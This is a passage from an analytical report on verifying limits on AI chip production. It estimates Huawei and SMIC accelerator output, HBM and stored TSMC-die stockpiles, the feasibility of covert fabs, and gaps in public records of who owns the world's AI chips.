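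Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say SMIC's 7 nm yields are poor because of an immature process, export controls and Huawei's large Ascend dies. They also think the NXT:1980, an older ASML machine that China could still import in 2025, can print 7 nm-class logic and probably finer, if somebody subsidises the low yield and throughput. The lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines therefore makes Chinese accelerators expensive, but a willing government can cover the extra cost.

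### What SMIC's wafers could become

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The number of accelerators each wafer can supply depends on die size and yield. Huawei's current Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 143 such dies. If defects are as common as in Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70 per cent yield, about 35 per cent of these larger dies would work. A wafer would then provide about 50 good dies, enough for 25 accelerators, or nearly 13 H100-equivalents.

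At that rate, a million Ascend 950s need about 40,000 wafers, less than 6 per cent of a year's capacity at the 2026 level. If SMIC used all of its advanced wafers for them, it could make about 18 million a year, equivalent to 9 million H100s. Even a verifier who knew SMIC's exact wafer capacity would know very little about its AI output, because that depends on how many of the wafers go to AI chips.

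Phone chips take many of the other wafers. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin phone processors since 2023, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (*Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*). At 137 square millimetres each and a 70 per cent yield, they would have taken about 310,000 wafers, enough for nearly 8 million Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could give up some of this production without leaving China short of phones, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy chips from TSMC.

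SMIC's accounts do little to narrow the range. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and nearly full use of capacity. If each wafer sold for $9,346, the price CSET reported for a TSMC 7 nm wafer in 2020, the estimated 60,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.7 billion a quarter, over half of SMIC's total revenue. The capacity estimate may be too high, or SMIC may charge less than TSMC did.

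SMIC may not be the only producer for long. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs fabs through a network of companies, and cite reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Huawei bought almost no fab equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest buyer.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's model starts from memory, which it considers the tightest limit on Huawei's production. It matches each supply of memory to the chip that can use it:

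| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stored HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI publishes the unit numbers and the total of 880,000. The split in the last column comes from counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the remainder to the 910C.

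Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the confidence intervals. No plausible error would close the gap, but the size of Huawei's output is much less certain.

Smuggling is the most speculative part of the model. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. The model also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator. Together, these two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese-made HBM fourfold. Without them, Chinese HBM would supply about 960,000 chips, and Huawei's total would be over 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

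News from late 2026 suggests that Epoch AI's domestic HBM figure is, if anything, too high. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. It also found no confirmed output from XMC, a smaller firm that Epoch AI expects to produce a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

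Without any Chinese HBM in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent. Huawei seems to expect memory from somewhere. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has also raised that chip's price by 60 per cent, citing a tight supply of components.

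Shipment data offer a separate check on Epoch AI's figure. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025. If the second half of 2026 exceeds the first by the same proportion as in 2025, the year's total would be about 1.5 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure.

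Outside estimates have not always agreed so well. For 2025, Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends and estimated 805,000, a fourfold difference for a closely watched company. Huawei's own sales claims are also hard to use. Its rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September that Ascends outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that he gave no sales figures. IDC put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips.

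### The other Chinese designers

A count of Huawei's chips leaves out a good deal of Chinese production. IDC put the whole Chinese market at 2.008 million accelerators in the first half of 2026 and gave these shares:

| Designer | Share of shipments | Approximate units in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 141,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
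| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |

The four smaller firms together shipped about 380,000 accelerators, two-thirds as many as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute. That fits IDC's numbers only if the other firms' chips average a bit over a third of an Ascend's computing power. If they matched the Ascend 950 instead, they would add nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents in a full year.

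These firms compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, so more chips for one can mean fewer for another. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028. Adding up forecasts for each company could count the same supply twice, so a verifier would do better to estimate the country's total supply of memory and wafers.

A verifier also can't tell from sales where a chip was made. Some Chinese designers have had chips fabricated abroad, and a verifier that already counts those chips at the foreign fab must not count them again as Chinese output.

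### A forecast that relied on HBM

In their forecast for 2026, published on 8 September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced logic production as China's bottleneck. CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, although SMIC could supply the logic for more than 5 million. Without foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than one million chips, and China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025.

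Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first six months. Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM was reasonable, since Epoch AI's later figure is 240,000 chips and the latest news suggests fewer. The stock of foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected, and their forecast explicitly left out smuggling. But even without foreign HBM, Epoch AI's mix comes to 990,000 chips, just within Patel and colleagues' limit of one million and more than three times the number they thought Chinese HBM could support.

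The difference is the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei announced on 18 September 2025, ten days after the forecast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Patel and colleagues had dismissed ordinary memory, including LPDDR (the low-power DRAM used in phones), as too slow for leading language models and large-scale use.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR uses something close to LPDDR. The chip holds as much memory as the 910C but reads it at half the speed, and it went into mass production when CXMT was making very little HBM. A purported photograph also shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own HBM. Tom's Hardware used the same description when a card with 112 GB of it went on sale in March 2026, while TrendForce presents it as a cheaper alternative to the newest HBM. Huawei hasn't named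 the manufacturer.

Whether HiBL is HBM or ordinary DRAM, it is a problem for a verifier who counts HBM. At 128 GB each, 750,000 chips hold 96 million GB, about four times what Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM makers to supply to Huawei in 2026. If HiBL is HBM, someone made a very large amount of it without outside analysts noticing. If it is ordinary DRAM, which seems more likely, Huawei has built nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents with memory that didn't come from an HBM plant.

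A verifier could cover the 950PR by counting ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. But counting HBM is useful because nearly all of it goes into AI chips, whereas AI accelerators use only a small part of ordinary DRAM. CXMT's three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. Assuming each wafer yields 1,500 GB of usable memory, all the 950PRs made in 2026 would need 64,000 wafers, less than 2 per cent of the three fabs' annual capacity.

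Slower memory does restrict the 950PR. Huawei sells the chip mainly for prefill, in which a model processes the user's prompt before it begins to answer. Prefill needs much less memory reading per calculation than producing the answer does. But the chip has 48 per cent of an H100's memory bandwidth, at 1.6 TB per second, and about 51 per cent of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Its ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is therefore close to that of the H100, on which companies trained many large models. Networking and software may hold the 950PR back, but its memory is not a safe reason for a verifier to leave it out of the count.

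### From 2027 to 2030

Huawei has moved up its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and Huawei says each generation will roughly double the computing power of the last. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is twice what people had expected. The earlier schedule and higher performance would both raise Epoch AI's projections if Huawei could get enough memory and wafers. Huawei has said that its chip manufacturing capacity remains constrained, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

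The 960 is to have 288 GB of Huawei's own HBM. In November 2026, the Russian article *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* described a Huawei memory design that bonds a stack of five whole wafers to a control chip. HBM makers normally connect the layers with vertical channels through the silicon. The details come only from a conference programme, and the design requires precise alignment, which could lower yields. Epoch AI notes that export controls don't cover wafer-bonding machines, so foreign suppliers' licence records would provide little evidence of this route.

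With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Its optimistic case for 2030 assumes China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI treats this as a rough scenario, because it had to guess the specifications of the 980 and some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month.

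Epoch AI compares these figures with Nvidia's to judge whether Huawei can compete, and concludes that it can't before 2030. A verifier cares more about the absolute amount of compute. The 880,000 H100-equivalents of 2026 would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000. In the optimistic case, Huawei would add about as much compute in 2030 alone as the whole world had at the start of 2026. If an agreement had stopped production at TSMC by then, Huawei's chips would make up most of the new supply.

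### When a known fab stays closed

A verifier whose inspectors are refused entry to a fab still knows where it is. Satellites can show whether the fab is running and growing, and equipment makers' sales records give some idea of its capacity. But the verifier can't tell how production is split between phone chips and accelerators. At 60,000 advanced wafers a month, accelerator output could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei's own fabs could raise the upper end.

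Memory supply narrows that range only as long as the accelerators need HBM. Customers' purchases and visible data centres narrow it further. Teardowns would identify the process used to make any chip that outsiders could buy, but would not show how many exist.

The draft agreement described earlier would halt production at a fab the verifier cannot inspect, and Koopmanschap and Barten would also block transfers of chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Blocking equipment would limit China's expansion more than its existing output. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and that Japanese and Dutch export controls often follow American ones by six months or more, which gives Chinese firms time to buy. A halt in a country that refuses to cooperate is therefore a political demand, and the verifier cannot assume that production has stopped.

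Xu says that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand at home. For now, then, a Chinese fab that the verifier can't inspect makes China's total compute uncertain but has little effect on estimates for other countries.

### Could a fab be secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert fabs for frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex. They expect this to hold for the coming years, but give no figures for the equipment, staff or power involved.

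They are very probably right about full-size fabs. Such plants cost billions of dollars, employ thousands of people and commonly draw around 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, and a full-size fab would also need a large clean room, ultrapure water and steady deliveries of gases and chemicals. Huawei tried to obscure the ownership of its fabs, but analysts found them through company records, construction and equipment spending. Even XMC's planned HBM line, for only 3,000 wafers a month, is public knowledge, although nobody seems to have tried hard to hide it.

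A secret fab could be small, though. At the yield assumed above, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 8,000 wafers, or 660 a month for a year, which is about 1 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity. The cost wouldn't shrink in proportion, since even a small line needs at least one machine for every step. But a single modern lithography machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour, so a line this small would need only one or two. Equipment records would have to account for individual machines to rule out such a fab.

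Yield would probably be the harder problem. Engineers improve a process by running many wafers through it and studying the defects, which is one reason Huawei tries new techniques on phone chips first. On a small, isolated line, yield would improve slowly and much of the output would be defective. A country that already ran a 7 nm-class fab could transfer its process and some of its staff to a secret one, so the states best able to build a secret fab are those with a known one. They have little reason to build one while their known fabs remain closed to inspectors.

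The memory would be easier to obtain. With chips like the 950PR, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 25 million GB, half a per cent of what CXMT's fabs could make in a year under the assumption above. Huawei has not publicly named its memory supplier, even though it ships hundreds of thousands of chips. The supplier probably uses a known fab, whose output is far easier to conceal than the building itself.

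Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become more feasible as the compute threshold falls, because a violation then needs fewer and simpler chips. They still expect hidden data centres to defeat the verifier first, because at any given threshold a data centre is smaller and harder to find than a fab. That ranking is plausible for a single search, but over several years a missed fab could do more damage because it keeps producing chips, while a missed data centre has only the chips it already held.

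One proposed safeguard is to track chipmaking machines as well as chips. This works best while the important machines come from a few foreign suppliers. Global Times reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese manufacturer, claims its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on domestic production lines. Those are dry lithography machines, which print coarser patterns than the immersion machines used to make SMIC's 7 nm-class chips. If Chinese firms learn to build immersion machines in quantity, the verifier will need access to the toolmakers as well as the fabs.

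## Dies and memory stored before controls took effect

Many of the accelerators that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies that TSMC had made before that year and Huawei had kept in storage. Inspectors who entered every chip fab in the world on 1 January 2025 would have been too late to count those dies. A die bank of this kind breaks the third premise, that chips enter use soon after they leave the fab, so the date of fabrication no longer shows when the computing power will appear. Dies usually wait about two months for packaging, but the last of Huawei's foreign dies may have waited more than a year and a half.

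### What makes a bank useful

A company can store almost any part of an accelerator, including whole wafers, cut dies and HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues think Huawei is also stockpiling the switches that link its chips. Suppliers of spare parts for aircraft hold unpackaged dies for ten years or more, so a stockpile of AI dies loses its value to newer chips long before the dies stop working.

The scarcest part limits what a bank can produce. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and 128 GB of HBM, which takes eight stacks of 16 GB each:

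chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after packaging.

The stored memory and dies also have to be compatible. According to Epoch AI, most of Huawei's stored memory consists of 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. The newer Ascend 950DT has room for only four stacks and needs at least 24 GB from each, so it cannot use the 16 GB stacks. Those have to go into the 910C, which needs the older logic dies.

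Packaging capacity then determines how quickly a stockpile becomes usable compute. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000. At that pace, Huawei would take about a year and a half to use up parts for a million chips.

### The Sophgo orders

American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September of that year. Huawei got its dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes Sophgo as a specialist in AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, with apparent links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. heise thought a connection with Huawei would be surprising because Bitmain depends on TSMC.

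TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the single-die predecessor of the 910C, and found a TSMC die inside, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported on 22 October. According to a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal (2025), TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI chips of 7 nm or finer, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted list as Huawei.

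TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples, along with components from Samsung and SK Hynix and an older type of HBM. In a statement quoted in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then.

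The teardowns are consistent with a stockpile of dies but don't prove that one existed. They show only who made the parts in a few samples, and those parts would look the same if deliveries of the same design had continued. The evidence that production ended comes mostly from TSMC itself. SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving wafers, although Patel and colleagues, from the same firm, later treated the Ascend dies as a finite stock.

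### Counting the dies

TSMC must know how many dies it made for Sophgo, but it hasn't published the number. Unnamed government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the number was more than 2 million. CSIS reports this in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, with the caveat "if true". Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design, which likely ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million. The three figures are compatible, since the officials gave only a minimum.

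Huawei's spending provides a rough check on the two die estimates. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At $9,346 each, the price CSET reported for 2020, that would be about 53,500 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, which gives about 4.3 million dies in all. TSMC would have needed a yield of 47 per cent to produce 2 million good dies, or 68 per cent to produce 2.9 million. Both yields are believable for a process as mature as TSMC's 7 nm, so the check supports the order of magnitude but doesn't show which estimate is better.

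Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would be consistent with purchases of about $500 million. Notebookcheck was probably wrong to report that TSMC had already received the fine. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau called a $252 million penalty against another company its second-highest ever (BIS 2026). Its $300 million fine against the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 was higher, so it could not also have imposed a billion-dollar fine by then.

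### The memory stockpile

Chinese buyers had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM. According to CSIS, the American plan to stop all sales of advanced HBM to China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. The government announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million memory stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators. They say 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived between the announcement of the controls and the start of enforcement, a period they describe first as one month and then as one quarter.

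It is hard to believe that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in one month unless it already had a large inventory. At 16 GB each, the stacks hold 112 million GB. At the $15 per gigabyte assumed earlier, the $18 billion HBM market of 2024 equals about 100 million GB a month from all manufacturers. Three months is more plausible, but even then Samsung would have sent China more than a third of the world's output for that period.

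Epoch AI puts the stockpile at more than 10 million stacks. This is probably not independent confirmation, because its calculation starts from the same figure of 13 million and assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. CSIS has separate but vaguer evidence from industry sources, who said that Huawei had stored enough HBM, mostly from Samsung and possibly obtained through shell companies, for at least a year of planned production.

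### From parts to computing power

At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 384 of these chips and performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System*, so each chip has about 0.79 times the peak speed of an H100. CSIS and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) both cite a lower figure, reportedly from DeepSeek, of about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running models. The 910Cs would therefore equal at most 1.1 million H100s based on peak speed, or about 0.9 million based on DeepSeek's result.

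Packaging losses lower both. CSIS heard from industry sources that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging:

| | 2 million dies | 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs before losses | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| 910Cs after losses | 750,000 | 1.09 million |
| H100-equivalents after losses | 450,000–590,000 | 650,000–860,000 |

Huawei put some of the dies into 910Bs, but this hardly changes the total, because a 910B has one die and roughly half the computing power of a two-die 910C.

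Memory reduces the higher estimate slightly. Both chips need four 16 GB stacks per die, so 2.9 million dies would take 11.6 million stacks, more than the 10.4 million that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei. Those 10.4 million stacks are enough for 1.3 million 910Cs before losses and 975,000 after, or roughly 590,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore had nearly enough stored memory for its stored dies, although dies from SMIC needed some of the same memory.

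The bank therefore equalled 4 or 5 per cent of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. It was far more significant for China, amounting to at least two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

### Running down the stocks

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI now expects the stored memory to last into 2026 but not beyond it. It subtracts the memory in Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 chips, including what packaging failures wasted, from Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile:

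memory left = 0.8 × 13 million × 16 GB − (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 45 million GB

The first 0.8 is Huawei's share and the second is the packaging yield. The remainder is enough for about 280,000 910Cs after further packaging losses. The use of smuggled memory in 2025 also left more of the stockpile for later, which adds 150,000 chips and brings the forecast for 2026 to 430,000.

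Small errors in either of the two large numbers behind this remainder can change it substantially. Before counting smuggled supplies, enough memory for only 150,000 chips would have been left if Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks, and enough for 410,000 if it received 90 per cent.

The TSMC dies could not have been enough for all those chips. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, those chips used at least 2.4 million dies. If TSMC had made them all, fewer than half a million of its 2.9 million dies would have remained for 2026, but 430,000 910Cs need more than a million. SMIC must have made up the difference, either in 2026 or by making dies for some of the earlier chips.

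News reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that the stocks were nearly gone. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the chip was no longer available. In September, The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported that the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 since the start of the year. Chinese chipmakers were also paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

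High demand could also explain the higher prices. The price of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses no HBM, rose about 30 per cent over the same period, more than the 910C's. Huawei hasn't published its inventory, so outsiders can't confirm that the stocks have run out.

Huawei may also have built up a second stockpile, from domestic dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or nearly 2.5 million dies, and they expected many of these to stay unpackaged for lack of HBM. Huawei's actual output that year needed only about 1.8 million dies from SMIC and TSMC together. If SMIC met the forecast, Huawei had several hundred thousand or more unused dies at the end of 2025. It could turn them into accelerators once it had suitable memory, without any new logic production for a verifier to count.

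### How notice fills a bank

The size of a bank depends on how long buyers have to prepare and how quickly suppliers can deliver:

parts stored when a rule starts = parts stored before the notice + months of notice × (parts delivered per month − parts used per month)

Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei used roughly half a million HBM stacks a month from late 2024 to the end of 2025. If it received 80 per cent of Samsung's last 7 million stacks, it obtained about 11 months' supply from that delivery alone, with a quarter's notice or perhaps only a month's. After packaging losses, those stacks were enough for about 315,000 to 415,000 H100-equivalents. CSIS calls the government's handling of the leak and the long wait that followed "an egregious failure".

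Huawei accumulated logic dies for a different reason. TSMC was already forbidden to supply Huawei, but nobody had noticed the sales. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the teardown. When a rule is already in force, a delay in detecting violations gives a buyer time to stockpile, just as advance notice of a new rule does.

An international agreement could give far more notice than the HBM controls did, since governments might negotiate in public for years. Anyone who expected a limit on production could order extra parts in the meantime. Scarcity would restrain them somewhat, because they would have to outbid companies that wanted the memory for immediate use. Samsung had memory to spare in 2024, but by late 2026 HBM was scarce everywhere. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Hynix told investors demand was overwhelming supply.

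A country with all the necessary parts would also usually do better to finish the chips and use them than to store the parts. The finished chips would be part of the baseline stock. A stockpile of loose parts is most likely where one component is missing, so the verifier should ask for declarations of dies and memory as well as finished accelerators.

Memory makers' shipping records could help check the declarations. If negotiators agreed at the start of talks that suppliers would keep these records, the verifier could later compare the memory delivered during the talks with the chips built using it. This would work only for suppliers that cooperate, and it would miss parts that were transferred again after delivery.

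### Could fab records have exposed Sophgo?

TSMC, the best-known chip manufacturer in the world, made the Sophgo dies. Inspectors could have counted TSMC's total output correctly and still assigned the dies to the wrong company. The volume would not have stood out either, because $500 million is less than 1 per cent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion.

The details of the order were more suspicious. Heim argues that TSMC should have refused it based on the design alone, because the chip was meant for AI, the customer was based in China, and Huawei was an obvious possible destination. An inspector could also have asked why a designer of specialised video chips needed millions of very large AI dies, and who would buy the finished accelerators.

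Following a design through the later stages of production would have provided a stronger check:

dies in storage = working dies made − dies packaged − dies scrapped

TSMC's records supply only the first term. The dies went to China, and the verifier would have needed access to packaging plants there to find the other two. Without that access, it could still have counted all the missing dies as potential compute. A figure of 2.9 million dies would then have given an upper limit of 1.45 million 910Cs, even if the verifier didn't know Huawei was involved.

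These warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. TSMC hasn't said publicly what it knew about the order, and TechInsights had a Huawei accelerator to examine. Before that chip was available, an inspector could have questioned Sophgo's story but would have had no Huawei product to compare the die with.

The United States responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which restricts advanced chip production to approved customers. CSIS warns that an approved designer might still pass chips to Huawei. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has continued to use shell companies to get server processors and network switches from TSMC. A count of AI dies would not include these parts, but buying them abroad would free capacity at SMIC to make more Ascend chips.

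## Finished chips that existed before counting began

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These chips would have been the baseline stock for an agreement that began on 1 January 2026. The fourth premise is that the verifier knows how large that stock is and who has it. Sales figures give a fair idea of the size, but they are much weaker evidence of who holds the chips now, and weaker still of where the chips are.

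### How outsiders assign chips to owners

The main public figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who bought the leading accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to ask how large a hidden cluster could be. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a company. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

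Koopmanschap and Barten call their units chips, but the units are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. The 15.7 million can also be reached by adding up H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assigns 14.3 million, or 71 per cent of the stock, to the five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, adds about 850,000 and xAI about 550,000.

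It matters to inspectors whether a stockpile is counted in chips or in H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents could be more than 3 million A100s, or about 250,000 of the average chip Nvidia is making in 2026.

"Traced" is also a generous word, because nobody followed these chips to their owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an estimate built from money. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies with the help of analysts' estimates, compares the result with their capital spending, and converts revenue into chips. The largest buyers get a discount, so each of their dollars buys more than the average dollar does:

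chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the large buyers' share of the market and d is their discount. If h is 50 per cent and d is 10 per cent, these buyers get about 6 per cent more chips than one would estimate from their spending.

The method can be far off for a single company. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives) in 2024, while Meta had planned to buy 340,000. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, but the difference of 116,000 chips is more than enough for a 100,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI's interval for the TPUs that Google owns runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million.

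The database also starts only in 2022 and covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out older V100s and A100s, chips from smaller Chinese designers, the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta designed for itself, and unsold stock. Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of a quarter's sales.

All these figures are a year old. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the total, so an agreement that began at the end of this year would start from a baseline more than twice as large.

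### Unattributed does not mean hidden

An owner missing from a public database may be perfectly well known to the chip's seller, the tax office and the local electricity company. Several quite different situations produce the same blank entry:

| Situation at the end of 2025 | Who could locate the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully held in China | Owner, often the seller | 1.12 million |
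| Owner known to the seller but unpublished | Owner and seller | Most of the 3.36 million |
| Smuggled into China | Present holder, perhaps a broker | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Lawfully resold | Present owner, perhaps the first buyer | Unknown |
| Sold but not yet running | Owner, server assembler or shipper | 4 to 8 million |

The rows overlap. The 3.36 million probably includes smuggled chips, since most of them seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies. Chips awaiting installation can belong to anyone.

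The last row is the largest. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Inspectors taking a first inventory would find millions of accelerators in crates and half-finished data halls. While companies are building this fast, uninstalled chips are poor evidence of a secret stockpile, but a declaration that covered only running chips would miss a large part of the baseline.

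The owner of a chip is also not always its user. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but a register of owners would still list those chips under xAI.

### Are about a million chips unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that much of the untraced 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving "on the order of a million" with no known owner. They don't show a calculation, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough one.

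Unlisted owners hold about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, and they account for most of the 3.36 million, so the Nvidia total is about 13 million. The world's stock tripled in 2025, which means that about two-thirds of it was new that year. Nvidia attributed 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments promote to give their countries computing power of their own. If those buyers paid average prices, they received:

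13 million × 2/3 × 15% ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents

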